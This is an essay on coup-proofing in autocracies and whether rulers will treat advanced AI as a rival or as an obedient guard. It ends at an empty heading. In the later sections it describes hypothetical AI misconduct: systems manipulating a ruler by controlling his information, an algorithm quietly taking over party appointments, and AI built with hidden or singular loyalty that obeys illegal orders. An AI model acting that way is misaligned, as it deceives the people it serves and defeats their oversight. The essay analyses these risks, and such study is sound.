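# Coup-proofing and AI: whether autocrats will fear it as a rival or want it as an obedient guard

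## Why rulers fear their own guards, and how coup-proofing works

Coup-proofing is the set of measures a ruler takes to stop a small group inside the regime from seizing power. Autocrats have long applied it to armies, secret police and powerful subordinates, and the question now is how they will apply it to advanced artificial intelligence (AI). One view is that rulers will fear AI as a rival. A second is that they will want obedient AI in place of unreliable people. A third is that their wish to stay in control makes them natural supporters of AI that its operators can direct and switch off. Each view assumes something about what autocrats fear, a subject political scientists had studied for decades before anyone connected it with AI.

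An autocrat is a ruler whom no free election can remove, whether a general, a party leader or a king. A coup is an illegal and open attempt by members of the regime to take executive power, backed by at least the threat of violence. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État* sets out a similar definition used by the political scientist Erica De Bruin. A coup differs from an assassination because the plotters want to control the state as well as remove the ruler. They need to capture a few critical points quickly and then get the rest of the government to accept the result.

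Insiders have been the main danger to autocrats for most of the period with good records. *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015) cites data by Milan Svolik showing that coups accounted for more than two-thirds of the unconstitutional changes of leader in dictatorships between 1945 and 2002. As a share of all exits from office, including lawful ones, coups fell from about half in the 1960s and 1970s to less than 10 percent in the decade or so to 2012, according to Good Authority's *Autocrats now more vulnerable to being ousted by revolt*. Popular revolt's share rose from 4 to 12 percent after the Cold War and reached a quarter in 2010–2012, according to SBS's *Strongmen have reason to fear the street*.

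Part of the decline has little to do with how well rulers protect themselves. *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies* (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz) reports that military regimes made up 38 percent of autocracies between 1940 and 1990 but less than a tenth afterwards. Western governments also changed their priorities when the Cold War ended. Coups are still a danger, however. *6+1 Questions* (De Bruin, 2021) lists attempts in Mali, Niger, Guinea, Chad, Sudan and Myanmar in 2021 alone, and nearly half of all coup attempts succeed.

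### Five measures in three countries

The standard account of coup-proofing comes from the Middle East. Officers attempted fifty-five coups in Arab states between March 1949 and the end of 1980, and half of them succeeded. Syria had fifteen successful coups between 1949 and 1970. Hafez al-Asad then took power there, and Saddam Hussein became president of Iraq in 1979. Both were still in office when Quinlivan published *Coup-Proofing* (1999), which examines how they stayed in power. It identifies five practices they shared with the Saudi royal family.

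The first concerns whom the ruler trusts. Quinlivan writes of a "community of trust", a family, tribe or sect whose members will act together. Saddam filled sensitive posts with men from his home town of Tikrit, used party files to check members' tribal backgrounds, and married two daughters to key officials. The pattern embarrassed the leadership so much that in 1976 it banned public figures from using names that showed their tribe or locality. In Syria, members of the Alawite minority held the main positions by 1970. A plotter who needs the commander of a tank unit near the palace must therefore approach one of the president's relatives or co-religionists, who has a lot to lose under another ruler and good reason to report the plot.

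But rulers who recruit from their own kin or sect soon run out of men. Alawites made up 12 percent of Syrians. Quinlivan calculates that if every Alawite man aged 20 to 39 had joined the security forces, they would have provided 13.7 members per 1,000 inhabitants. Slightly more than 2 uniformed police officers per 1,000 are enough in the United States, but keeping order by force in Ulster took as many as 20. Saddam's own tribe made up 0.1 percent of Iraqis. A small community can fill the posts that decide whether a coup succeeds but not a field army, so a ruler with enemies abroad has to arm people he does not trust.

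To guard against coups, some rulers build a parallel army that stands outside the defence ministry, answers to them through its own chain of command and keeps its best units near the capital. This is a form of counterbalancing, which means setting armed or security bodies against one another so that none can act alone. In an interview for Hamilton College's *De Bruin Book Addresses Hot Topic*, De Bruin called it crucial that the additional forces report to the regime independently of the military. The parallel army must be able to fight, and perhaps beat, whatever disloyal troops can reach the centres of government, but it does not have to win a civil war. Officers plotting a coup then have to plan for a battle, which takes far more men than arresting the ruler. The Saudi National Guard recruits from the tribes that stood by the kingdom's founder, Ibn Saud, in a revolt of 1929. In the 1970s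 the Saudis moved the regular army to military cities on the country's edges and placed guard garrisons between it and Riyadh. When Saddam committed his Republican Guard, then a single brigade, against Iran in 1980, the regime sent one of its units back to Baghdad.

Security agencies with overlapping duties make it harder to keep a plot secret. In June 1973 Nazim Kzar, then the Iraqi regime's only security chief, nearly overthrew it with a badly organised conspiracy that had little political support. The regime then created more agencies. One of them, the Military Security Service, had 5,000 men, enough to put agents into every formation of the army. Quinlivan compares the arrangement to a market in which several sellers of security compete for one demanding buyer. An agency that misses a conspiracy has to expect that a competitor will report it. Shared guilt also makes it harder for security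 men to change sides, because they expect the regime's enemies to kill them. When Kurdish rebels took a prison defended by 300 secret policemen and guards, none of the defenders survived.

The fourth measure is to train officers well. Quinlivan argues that this makes plots easier to detect, because a competent officer will plan a coup as he would any other operation. He assumes that the parallel army will resist, works out that he needs some multiple of its strength, and brings in more units. That means more conspirators and more messages between them for the security agencies to intercept. The argument is ingenious but probably the least secure of the five. Böhmelt, Escribà Folch and Pilster, in *Pitfalls of Professionalism?*, study whether military academies raise the risk of coups.

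Rulers need money for all of these measures, and they also use it to buy support directly. The Saudi state passes subsidies to loyal tribes through the National Guard. Syria had less oil, so its rulers handed out import licences and let security officials profit from smuggling across the Lebanese border. An officer who joins a plot risks that income and whatever his relatives and tribe receive.

These forces can also threaten the ruler they protect, since each needs a commander who could turn on him. Hafez al-Asad gave Syria's first parallel force, the Defense Companies, to his brother Rifaat. When Asad fell ill in late 1983, Rifaat's four brigades were the largest force in Damascus, and the president began to suspect that his brother meant to succeed him. Asad brought the Special Forces and part of an armoured division into the capital. The two sides faced each other there for over a month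 in early 1984, until the brothers met and Rifaat backed down. In Iraq, the Republican Guard grew to twenty-eight brigades, far too many to fill with men from Tikrit, Saddam's home area. After the Gulf War of 1991, Saddam formed a Special Republican Guard, whose task included protecting the regime from the ordinary Republican Guard.

### The guardianship dilemma

A force strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to remove him. Political scientists call this the guardianship dilemma. Machiavelli described it in mercenary captains, warning that a prince cannot trust able ones and that incompetent ones will ruin him by losing. McMahon and Slantchev dispute most writers' view that foreign threats worsen the dilemma by forcing the ruler to build a bigger army. They argue that whoever seizes the state also inherits its enemies, which makes a coup less attractive. The officers who overthrew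 Mali's president in March 2012, for example, still had a Tuareg rebellion to fight.

In their model, a ruler appoints a general of competence θ and gives him resources m. The general's force has strength θm, and the ruler's own defences have strength 1. The general draws a benefit b from the existing order, on a scale from 0 (death or prison) to 1 (ruling the country himself). A coup lowers his payoff by c and succeeds with probability θm/(θm + 1). Afterwards a foreign or domestic threat of size T arrives, and the general, if he is still in command, defeats it with probability θm/(θm + T). If he loses, he gets nothing.

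Loyalty is therefore worth b × θm/(θm + T) to him, and a coup is worth θm/(θm + 1) × θm/(θm + T) − c. Setting one against the other and solving for T gives the condition under which he stays loyal:

T ≥ (θm/c) × [θm/(θm + 1) − (b + c)]

The general stays loyal if the outside threat is at or above a certain threshold. This threshold rises with the strength of his force and falls as his benefits under the regime and the cost of a coup increase.

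McMahon and Slantchev draw their graphs with b = 0.25 and c = 0.30. With those values, if the general's force is three times as strong as the ruler's defences, the threshold is 2. Against a threat of size 1, the general can expect 0.19 from loyalty and 0.26 from a coup, so he rebels. Against a threat of size 4, he can expect 0.11 from loyalty and 0.02 from a coup, so he does not. A more dangerous enemy makes ruling the country less valuable, since the new ruler may soon lose it, but the losses from staging a coup stay the same.

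A ruler who knows the size of the threat can always stay on the safe side of the threshold. He can choose generals from groups that benefit from the regime, make coups more damaging to those who attempt them, or keep the army short of resources. But an army short of resources is less likely to beat the enemy. With the same numbers, a threat of size 1 and a general of competence 16, the ruler would like a force of strength 3 but has to stop at about 2.2, which lowers the chance of winning from 75 to 69 percent.

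In this version of the model no coup ever happens, which hardly fits the historical record. McMahon and Slantchev explain coups by arguing that generals know more about the enemy than rulers do. A ruler who expects a large threat gives the general a strong army, and the general rebels if he sees that the threat is small. A ruler who expects a small threat keeps an army that is loyal but too weak to meet a large one. Studies they cite find fewer coups during wars and crises. This fits the model, but it also fits the simpler idea that an army at the front has less opportunity to plot.

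A related problem is the loyalty-competence trade-off, in which the ruler chooses between able subordinates who could threaten him and loyal ones who perform worse. Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin argued in 2011 that dictators deliberately hire less able ministers, because able ones are better at judging when they would gain from betrayal. McMahon and Slantchev think the ruler doesn't have to make this choice. They argue that he pays nothing for competence but must pay for troops and weapons, so he should hire the best general available and limit the forces that general commands.

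McMahon and Slantchev tracked the 27 members of Iraq's 1987–88 high command other than Saddam himself. If Saddam had tolerated able generals only because of the war with Iran, he should have removed them once it ended. By 1990 or 1991, however, eleven still held the same post and eight had been promoted; two had died, two had retired, and four could not be traced. McMahon and Slantchev call this evidence only suggestive. It covers one country, and by the end of the period Iraq was at war again, over Kuwait, so the outside threat had not clearly gone away. Their model also does not separately account for a general's prestige or talent for conspiracy, which a ruler can hardly limit as he can limit the general's tanks. The trade-off probably still holds in a weaker form, in which rulers promote competent officers when they fear defeat more than they fear their officers. Saddam did so in 1987,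 when he expanded the Republican Guard and moved capable officers into it.

*Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* (Paine 2022) raises a more basic objection, which is that guards can be disloyal either by seizing power themselves or by standing aside while a crowd or a rebel movement seizes it. Competent armies often survive a change of regime intact, so their officers have little reason to risk much for the ruler. McMahon and Slantchev's loyalty condition assumes that the general gets nothing if the outsiders win. If he would have a command under the next government, the outside threat no longer keeps him loyal. Paine concludes that only radical movements, which endanger the whole elite, make a competent army loyal, and that rulers therefore put competence first only in narrow circumstances.

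### What coup-proofing achieves, and at what price

The measures are popular, but it is hard to establish whether they work because many early studies focused on rulers who had counterbalanced their armies and stayed in power. De Bruin included the failures in a dataset of security forces in 110 countries over fifty years, which she compiled from more than 2,200 documents, memoirs, press reports and other sources. She found that coup attempts are less likely to succeed when rulers counterbalance their armies, but they are no less common. Creating a new force raises the odds of an attempt in the following year, apparently because regular officers resent it.

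De Bruin also closely studied sixteen coup attempts, four of which succeeded. Plotters can struggle to coordinate across separate forces, but that mattered less than resistance to the coup. *Preventing Coups d'état*, the article her book grew from, likewise argues that counterbalancing works mainly by giving some soldiers a reason to fight the coup. A presidential guard, for example, can expect the new rulers to demote or disband it.

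The kind of force seems to make a difference. New militias and new intelligence services raised the risk of a coup attempt in the next year, while De Bruin found no significant effect for presidential guards or militarised police. The causation may run the other way, since a ruler who already senses a plot is more likely to create a new guard. The Strategy Bridge notes that De Bruin acknowledges her data cannot exclude this explanation.

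Albrecht, in *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, is more sceptical. His data cover 1950 to 2013 in the Middle East and North Africa, the region from which Quinlivan drew his theory. Coups became less frequent there, but a ruler's risk of falling to one during his time in office stayed the same, even if he had coup-proofed his regime. Both findings can be true if rulers last longer. Plotters strike either just after a change of power or when a ruler has stayed so long that he has become a lame duck, and they are more likely to succeed when the central military leadership supports them. This evidence suggests that coup-proofing delays coups more than it prevents them.

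*Rethinking Coup Risk* calls the evidence on counterbalancing quite mixed and cites studies on both sides. Some of the disagreement may come from treating all plotters alike. Albrecht and Eibl (2018) argue that the best preventive strategy depends on whether the plotters are senior officers or lower-ranking combat officers, who have different motives and means. Timing may matter too. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025) examines how a failed coup affects a dictator's attempts to split his forces, which can otherwise provoke military retaliation. The safest reading is that dividing the forces makes a coup harder to complete but probably doesn't make officers less inclined to try.

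The drawbacks of coup-proofing are better established. An armed counterweight makes a coup attempt more likely to grow into a civil war. De Bruin compares two coups in the Dominican Republic, a bloodless one in 1963 and one in 1965 that escalated. Using data on authoritarian regimes from 1971 to 2011, Powell (2017) found that heavy coup-proofing is associated with considerably more civil war when the risk of a coup is high and with no difference when it is low.

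De Bruin credits Caitlin Talmadge's book *The Dictator's Army*, among other work, with showing that coup-proofing can also make armies fight worse. Quinlivan argues that most of the damage occurs above the level of the single unit, because parallel forces often have better weapons and training than the regular army but do not combine well with it. Before the 1973 war with Israel, Egypt and Syria each received several hundred new Soviet T-62 tanks. The Egyptians gave theirs to the brigades that crossed the Suez Canal. The Syrians kept theirs for the Republican Guards and two reserve divisions, so the first assault used older equipment, and the guard then lost much of its T-62 force in an isolated attack on the third day. Iraq's chief of staff in 1990 later said that the Republican Guard had invaded Kuwait without his knowledge. Talmadge argued in an earlier article that a serious enough foreign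 threat can make a ruler relax such controls, so the damage is not fixed.

### Two ways for a guard to fail

Quinlivan observes that an army endangers a regime by acting, while security services endanger it by failing to act. In Iraq in 1991, after the defeat in Kuwait, regular army soldiers rebelled in Basra, and within six days the revolt had reached Karbala, just south of the capital. Baghdad stayed quiet. The police and security units there remained at their posts, unlike the police in Petrograd in 1917, who deserted. Republican Guard brigades were standing by, and the regime survived.

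An autocrat therefore has to know whether any new kind of guard can turn on him and whether it will act when he gives the order. A remedy for one problem can make the other worse. Separate chains of command and rival headquarters hinder a conspiracy, but they also slow the army down when the ruler urgently needs it. Complicity in the regime's crimes gives a secret policeman a strong reason to go on shooting, but it does nothing to stop his chief from attempting a coup, as Nazim Kzar did. If a guard were safe on both counts, the ruler could give it the best weapons and the most capable command, and he would not need a second force to watch it.

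## The case that rulers should fear AI as a rival

The historian Yuval Noah Harari thinks AI is about the worst guard an autocrat could choose. He argues this in his 2024 book *Nexus* and in several interviews. He put it most bluntly to Nathan Gardels in *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, saying that a dictator who adopts AI takes on a subordinate far more powerful than himself and has no chance of controlling it.

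Harari starts from the fact that autocrats mostly fall to insiders. He points out that no democratic revolution toppled a Roman emperor, but generals, governors, wives and cousins killed, deposed or manipulated dozens of emperors. In Spotmedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators* he makes the same claim about Soviet leaders. Coup data support him for most of the period since 1945, though he understates popular revolt, which has become more common since the Cold War. He also counts manipulation as a danger. Coup data miss it because a manipulated ruler stays in office.

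Autocracies are vulnerable to manipulation because one person holds all the power, so whoever controls that person controls the country. Harari thinks autocrats are easy targets because they tend to be paranoid, and he mentions the concubines, eunuchs and counsellors who learned to manipulate rulers at imperial courts. An AI system that advised the ruler would be in the same position, with far more information than those courtiers had.

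### Sejanus and Tiberius

In *Nexus*, Harari uses the example of Tiberius, who ruled Rome from AD 14 to 37, and Sejanus, who commanded his bodyguard, the Praetorian Guard. Sejanus gathered the Guard's scattered units into a single camp at Rome. After Tiberius left the city in AD 26 and soon settled on Capri, Sejanus controlled who could see him, and the Guard's soldiers carried much of his correspondence. Harari concludes that power lies where the channels of information meet, and that Tiberius became Sejanus's puppet by letting them meet in him.

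Tiberius escaped the threat from Sejanus, the commander of his Guard, because a warning reached him by a route that Sejanus did not control and because someone else could take over the Guard. According to the ancient historian Josephus, Tiberius's sister-in-law Antonia sent the warning by a trusted slave. In AD 31 he secretly gave command of the Guard to another officer, Macro, and sent the Senate a letter denouncing Sejanus, who was dead by the end of the day. A ruler who relied on AI would likewise need a source of information outside the system and people who could do its work if he switched it off. The Roman historian Tacitus claims that Macro later had Tiberius smothered, so even these safeguards might not protect a ruler for long.

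Harari thinks a modern ruler could lose control more gradually, by delegating. *Viral Alarm* (Barmé, 2020) includes a conversation in which Harari imagines this happening to the Chinese Communist Party. The party's top leaders still choose one another but let an algorithm appoint local officials. It tracks all 80 million party members and learns from the results. Soon nobody understands why it promotes one person over another, but the leaders trust it. By the time they want the power back, the algorithm has chosen everyone below them.

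Stalin built his position in the 1920s largely by controlling party appointments, so control of appointments can be a route to power. But his appointees knew they owed him their jobs, and he knew what he wanted from them. Officials appointed by an algorithm would owe it nothing once somebody switched it off, and the leaders could still dismiss them. The scenario more convincingly describes a leadership that no longer knows why its own officials hold their posts. For the algorithm to seize power, it would need some aim that its appointees served.

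Harari thinks an AI could become a ruler's rival even if gaining power is not its goal. He points to Facebook's part in the violence against the Rohingya minority in Myanmar in 2016–17. The company set its algorithms to increase the time people spent on the site, and through trial and error they came to promote outrage. Facebook's internal research, cited in Spotmedia's interview, estimated that the software had auto-played 53 percent of the videos people watched in Myanmar. Similarly, a system instructed to keep a ruler safe might get better results by deciding what he reads. The parallel is only partial, because the algorithms did terrible harm to other people but still got Facebook the attention it had asked for, and the company could have changed them.

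### Why threats do not work on software

Many human subordinates obey a ruler because they fear him. According to SuperSummary's study guide to *Nexus*, Harari argues that this doesn't work on bots because they are immune to fear and punishment.

He illustrates it with what he calls the alignment problem, Russian-style. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its makers intend. Russia's constitution guarantees free speech and forbids censorship, but few Russians are naive enough to rely on it. A chatbot trained to uphold Russian law and values might take the text literally, compare it with what the government does, and criticise the government. People notice the same contradiction but are afraid to mention it. The engineers would have to teach the chatbot to respect the constitution without believing its guarantees.

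This is probably too simple as a prediction about chatbots. Language models learn from the way people write about politics as well as from official texts, so a good one can learn that the promise is not kept. Developers can also train it to avoid the subject, and governments already regulate what chatbots may say. Keeping the knowledge out is harder, because an AI system that gives a ruler useful advice about his country needs accurate information about how the country works, including how far its constitution is followed. Still, a chatbot that embarrasses the president by criticising him is far from replacing him.

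In *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025), Scott Veitch, a legal scholar at the University of Hong Kong, extends the argument about fear to loyalty. He uses "a-legality" for power that the law cannot classify as legal or illegal. Law works on people, who can understand a rule and suffer for breaking it. He argues that trying to apply it to autonomous AI is like reading a criminal statute to a horse. The police cannot jail an AI agent or force a confession from it, and it may be able to move or copy itself. A regime also cannot appeal to its honour, its spirit of sacrifice or its commitment to the Party. Veitch concludes that machine loyalty is "no loyalty at all", because the agent can only simulate such feelings.

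A ruler might reply that he has never been able to tell whether his generals are truly loyal either. Officers often fake loyalty, and what he needs from them is the right conduct. If a machine reliably follows orders, it doesn't need to be loyal, any more than a tank does. Veitch's conclusion therefore also depends on AI developing in ways its makers can neither predict nor align. He argues that punishment would fail in that case, but he mostly assumes that AI will develop this way. Experiments are needed to find out whether AI systems obey.

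His point counts more against the traditional methods of coup-proofing, which rely on kinship, money and shared guilt. A machine has no relatives in the regime and no illicit income to lose. In McMahon and Slantchev's model, a general who gets nothing from the regime and loses nothing by a coup rebels no matter how large the outside threat is, because any chance of ruling is better than nothing.

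This result still assumes a general who wants to rule. An AI that doesn't value ruling, or anything that power could get it, has no reason to rebel even if nothing deters it. Harari and Veitch explain well why a ruler could not frighten or bribe a disloyal machine, but they say much less about why it would be disloyal.

### The machine, its builders and the man with access

Writers on this subject often call AI a rival without saying whether they mean the system itself, the people who build it, or a subordinate who gains access to it. A ruler would have to guard against each differently.

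To protect himself against the system itself, a ruler would want independent information, limits on what it can do without approval, and a reliable way to turn it off. No machine has ever taken power from a ruler, so the evidence consists of analogies with people and cases such as Myanmar. In *The Doom Nexus* (2025), Niall Ferguson, also a historian, calls the alarmism about AI in Harari's book "based on shallow scholarship". At least on dictators, the history is much less doubtful than the argument's step from ambitious human subordinates to software.

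A ruler can bribe, threaten or arrest the people who build his AI, but he may be unable to check their work. This is a principal-agent problem, the difficulty of controlling a subordinate who has other aims and better information. Veitch cites the writer Jamie Susskind, who argues that programmers now set many of the rules other people have to live under. Veitch also notes that in 2021 the chief technology officer of Palantir, an American data company, described its mission as becoming the US government's central operating system. A firm in that position can gain power over a government that depends on its product, even if no machine disobeys orders. Its engineers might also build in a hidden loyalty, meaning the system secretly obeys someone other than its apparent owner.

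Sejanus best fits the role of the subordinate with access. His modern counterpart would be a security chief who runs the ruler's AI and can change the data it receives, its instructions or the summaries the ruler reads. An obedient AI would suit him better than a rebellious one because it would do what he tells it. Making AI more obedient therefore reduces the danger from the system but may increase the danger from whoever can give it orders.

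The obvious way for a ruler to protect himself from a new Sejanus is to keep the system away from everyone else, but then he becomes more dependent on it and nobody around him can tell him when it is wrong. Dividing access among several officials would give him more chances to catch a mistake or a fraud, but it would also give more people access they might misuse. Rulers have faced much the same choice with their security services.

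### Are decentralised states harder to capture?

Harari argues that dictatorships are far more vulnerable to an AI takeover than democracies. An AI system that learned to manipulate the president of the United States might still face opposition from Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors, the press, large companies and campaign groups. In an authoritarian state, he told Spotmedia, it would have to manipulate "just a single paranoid individual".

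Most autocracies are more complicated than this. Saddam Hussein's Iraq had several competing security agencies and more than one army, and in Harari's Chinese example the algorithm has to win the trust of a handful of leaders. Yet these divisions give little protection against someone who controls the ruler. Coup-proofing makes that control more valuable, because it splits the state into parts that cannot act together without him. An AI adviser he trusted could issue orders to all of them in his name.

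The other half of the claim, that democracies are hard to capture, is less secure. Harari says that an algorithm would first have to win the trust of millions, but he also warns that AI can manipulate people on that scale and that democracy collapses if most voices in public debate are bots. Veitch doubts that democratic institutions can restrain AI at all. He argues that they have never had much control over private economic power, and that governments now buy AI for their basic functions from the companies they would have to restrain. Having separate institutions would also protect a democracy less if they all relied on the same few suppliers.

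Harari's comparison therefore holds best for the danger he has in mind, an AI system that gains power by winning over one leader. A decentralised state has less of an advantage against a dominant supplier or mass persuasion. These conclusions rest on reasoning about institutions, since nobody has observed an AI takeover of either kind of state.

### Rulers who should be afraid may not be

Harari advised rulers such as Vladimir Putin and Nicolás Maduro, then president of Venezuela, not to rush to embrace AI, which suggests he didn't think they were already frightened of it. GZERO Media's *AI is a "social weapon of mass destruction" to humanity* reports that AI is scaring dictators as much as democratic leaders, but the Harari remark it offers in support, that dictators "have problems too", is about their situation rather than their feelings.

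He expects some rulers to trust AI. He calls dictators "the weakest spot in humanity's anti-AI shield", as SuperSummary quotes him, because regimes that treat their leader as infallible may come to treat AI the same way. In the conversation that Barmé published, he says that people at the top of an authoritarian system are already inclined to believe that somebody can collect all the information and know best, and that they only need enough trust in the algorithm to believe this of AI.

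Rulers may also be tempted to rely on AI for practical reasons. Harari cites a common explanation that the Soviet economy failed because officials at the centre could not process all the information they collected. AI can handle far more, so it might make centralised rule work better. He adds that AI would still make mistakes, and that a dictatorship has no independent courts or press to correct them.

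Even a ruler who distrusts his AI may find it hard to ignore. In *Nexus*, Harari imagines a security algorithm warning a dictator that his defence minister is about to have him killed, and offering to kill the minister first. The dictator dies if he ignores a true warning, but if he acts on a false one, he lets the algorithm choose his ministers. To find out whether a warning was true, he would need investigators who did not depend on the algorithm and could safely tell him it was wrong. But as SuperSummary notes, institutions strong enough to regulate AI could also limit the dictator's own power.

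## The case that rulers will want obedient AI in place of people

Every ruler depends on people who can disobey him. Soldiers may refuse to shoot, police may stay home, and officials may quietly do nothing. An autocrat who has prevented every coup can still fall if his men stand aside during mass protests. An AI that reliably followed his orders would neither overthrow nor desert him, so some writers expect rulers to want AI more than they fear it.

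### When the guards hold back

On 8 October 1989 Erich Honecker, the East German leader, ordered his regional party chiefs to prevent further "riots" from the start. The regime assembled about 8,000 police, secret policemen, soldiers and factory militiamen for the next day's demonstration in Leipzig, according to the historian Hans-Hermann Hertle in *Mit polizeilichen Mitteln ist dieser Erscheinung nicht mehr zu begegnen* (roughly, "police methods can no longer deal with this"). They were to push the crowd away or, if a march formed, to split it, surround the parts and arrest the ringleaders. They had rehearsed this the day before the demonstration.

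The police had expected up to 50,000 people, but more than 70,000 marched. At 6.35 p.m. the interior minister agreed that the district police chief could protect his men instead of attacking. The acting district party leader then ordered the forces to act only if the marchers became violent. He had telephoned Egon Krenz, a senior member of the leadership in Berlin, to ask whether to break up the march at the railway station, but the marchers had passed the station before Krenz rang back. According to the BBC's *East Germany 1989*, Honecker quit on 18 October and the Berlin Wall fell on 9 November.

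In Hertle's account, nobody refuses an order to shoot. Schneider writes in *The Triumph of Nonviolence in Leipzig* that it is still unclear whether a special order to shoot existed. The clearest refusals came from the factory militias. Only one battalion appeared at full strength, and half of the militiamen stayed at home or changed sides. Hertle thinks the size of the crowd made the rest unwilling to act. Honecker therefore had commanders who would not attack, as well as men who refused to turn up.

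Egypt's army refused more openly, announcing on 31 January 2011 that it would not use force against the protesters. President Hosni Mubarak resigned on 11 February, and the generals then governed the country in his place.

The evidence from Tunisia is weaker, though writers often cite it too. Signé and Smida, in *Actions of the Tunisian Army in Gafsa in 2008*, write that the army's chief of staff, Rachid Ammar, refused an order to shoot at protesters two days before President Ben Ali fled in January 2011. But in April 2011 Ammar testified that he had never received such an order, as Grewal points out in *How Disinformation Fueled the Tunisian Revolution*. The rumour still emboldened the protesters and confused the regime. Wolf (2024), in *How Erroneous Beliefs Trigger Authoritarian Collapse*, likewise argues that neither the protests nor the army's role is enough to explain Ben Ali's fall.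 If they are right, the belief that a ruler's guards will refuse to shoot can be enough to bring him down.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that a state's security forces tie it to its people in two ways. First, a government cannot do too much harm to its forces, or to the part of the population they come from, because the forces could overthrow it or let others do so. Second, a whole organisation or a single policeman may decline to carry out an order. AI that took over much of the forces' work would weaken both ties. It might also predict unrest and stop it early, which would make it harder for the population to turn to revolution as a last resort.

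Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, made a similar claim in January 2026. He writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that today's autocracies need people to carry out their orders, and that "humans often have limits in how inhumane they are willing to be". He thinks autocracies with powerful AI would not have such limits.

This is only partly true of the past. Chinese troops did shoot in June 1989, and many of the Leipzig marchers feared that their own police would do the same. Saddam Hussein's police in Baghdad stayed at their posts in 1991. Human reluctance doesn't reliably protect the public, but it worries a ruler no less, because he can't know beforehand whether his guards will obey.

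### Replacing people step by step

Forethought's report *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, gives the most detailed account of how a leader might do without such people. It concerns AI, not yet in existence when they wrote, that outperforms the best human experts at weapons development, strategy and cyber attack, and that can run robots able to replace soldiers. They argue that a leader could give such AI a singular loyalty, meaning that it obeys one person or a small group rather than the law or an institution. Because this loyalty would be built in, the leader would not have to win and keep it, as with human staff.

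For a head of state, the route could begin in the civil service. In one of the report's scenarios, a popular president puts AI systems throughout the executive branch, requires them to prioritise his directives and allows only minimal checks on whether they comply with the law. Officials resign and the media protest, but the courts let him go ahead. He now has far more subordinates, and they do not refuse orders or report them to the press. Governments hold many legal powers that they lack the staff to use, and cheap AI labour would let him watch his opponents more closely and prosecute them selectively. Forethought worries particularly about bodies such as electoral commissions, whose staff are meant to check the executive.

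The army would probably be harder to automate, because militaries are cautious about handing weapons to machines. But tension with a foreign rival can overcome that caution. In a second scenario, officials rush to buy robots that replace soldiers, and the head of state, as commander-in-chief, insists that the robots obey him. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state without making clear which comes first, so in some situations the robots will carry out his illegal orders. He doesn't have to automate the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other units from intervening.

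Once a ruler has seized power, strikes and civil disobedience may achieve little, because machines can do the strikers' work. Eventually he can replace even the allies who helped him.

Forethought writes mainly about democracies, but it says the danger exists under any political system and that "even dictators rely on others". An autocrat already in office could skip much of the route, since he has no free election to win and no independent court to persuade. Developers would also find it easier to decide whether an AI should put the law or the leader first, because nobody around him expects a weapon to refuse his orders on legal grounds. He would most want the final step, replacing his allies with AI.

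Those allies are also his main obstacle. The people who object in a democracy are judges, journalists and civil servants, but in an autocracy they include generals and security chiefs, who command their own troops and can see that the new machines will make them dispensable. De Bruin's data suggest that a new guard can provoke regular officers into a coup attempt, and a force meant to replace all the others would give them a stronger reason to act. A careful ruler would probably introduce the machines as equipment for his existing units and remove the people later.

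### Why a coup-proofed regime gains most

A ruler who fears his officers has more to gain from AI, because he has kept his army weaker to protect himself from them. A president whose army has never tried to overthrow him can already appoint his best officers and give them what they need, though AI might save him money and reduce casualties.

In McMahon and Slantchev's model, a ruler has to deny his general full military force. The ruler could have that force under an AI commander with no wish to rule. If the AI also reported honestly on the enemy, the ruler would avoid misjudging threats, which leads to coups in the model.

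Kulveit and colleagues describe the same appeal of using AI in government offices. They write that, unlike human officials, AI systems do not build independent power bases, take part in corruption or challenge authority out of personal conviction, as long as someone has managed to control them. A ruler would then have competent AI systems that would not become rivals, and would no longer face a trade-off between loyalty and competence.

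In Paine's account, competent officers may stand aside because they expect to keep their careers under the next government. A machine has no career to protect and no relatives in the crowd, so it lacks these reasons to stand aside.

Even partial automation could help a regime that trusts only a small community. By Quinlivan's figures, if one in ten Alawite men aged 20 to 39 had joined Syria's security forces, each would have had to do the work of about fifteen people to match the heaviest policing in Ulster. If machines made this possible, the ruler could choose every operator from his own sect and would no longer have to arm outsiders.

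Amodei worries that democracies could have too few "fingers on the button", so that a handful of people could run an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation. An autocrat would have a reason to buy such an army because it wouldn't depend on that cooperation.

The same reasoning applies to informers and censors, who may exaggerate, take bribes or protect their friends. The political scientist Molly Roberts, interviewed in Truex's *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, says AI might reduce this principal-agent problem, because a government could rely on a machine instead of people with other incentives. But neither she nor Jennifer Pan, also interviewed there, thinks AI necessarily favours autocrats. Activists can use it too, and people change their behaviour once they learn how the state watches them.

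### Can the machines do the work?

All of this assumes that machines can do a guard's job, that they will obey, and that the ruler can check both before he gives up his human guards.

In *Our Military Is Built for the Wrong Century*, an interview with Ross Douthat, the defence-industry executive Christian Brose says that attack drones took over most of the killing on the Ukrainian front once the lines hardened. But the drones still depend on people. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that drone warfare there was "not fully autonomous yet". In a statement broadcast by WBUR (2026) in March, he said that current AI is "nowhere near reliable enough" for fully autonomous weapons because its developers have not solved its basic unpredictability. He had a reason to stress this, since he was explaining why he would not let the US military use his company's AI without restrictions. But in a later essay,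 he again says that a fully automated drone army "sounds like science fiction today", although he expects that it could one day obey unlawful orders that trained soldiers would be more likely to object to.

Controlling a city is also a different job from killing soldiers at the front. The forces in Leipzig were supposed to move tens of thousands of people off a ring road, pick out the leaders and arrest them. A ruler willing to kill indiscriminately could use less skilled machines, but most rulers also want a functioning city afterwards. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run and that mass production might bring this below $1, but adds that robots need significant technical progress before they can match people at every task. For now, AI and drones can reduce the number of people a ruler needs for some kinds of violence, but the remaining operators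 can still refuse.

Censorship may weaken the software a regime uses to identify opponents. Roberts describes an argument by the political scientist Eddie Yang that censorship deprives a regime's AI of examples to learn from, because people who censor themselves in normal times leave few records of open dissent. When they speak out in a crisis, which is when the ruler most needs the software, it may fail to recognise what they are saying.

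### Would they obey, and how would he know?

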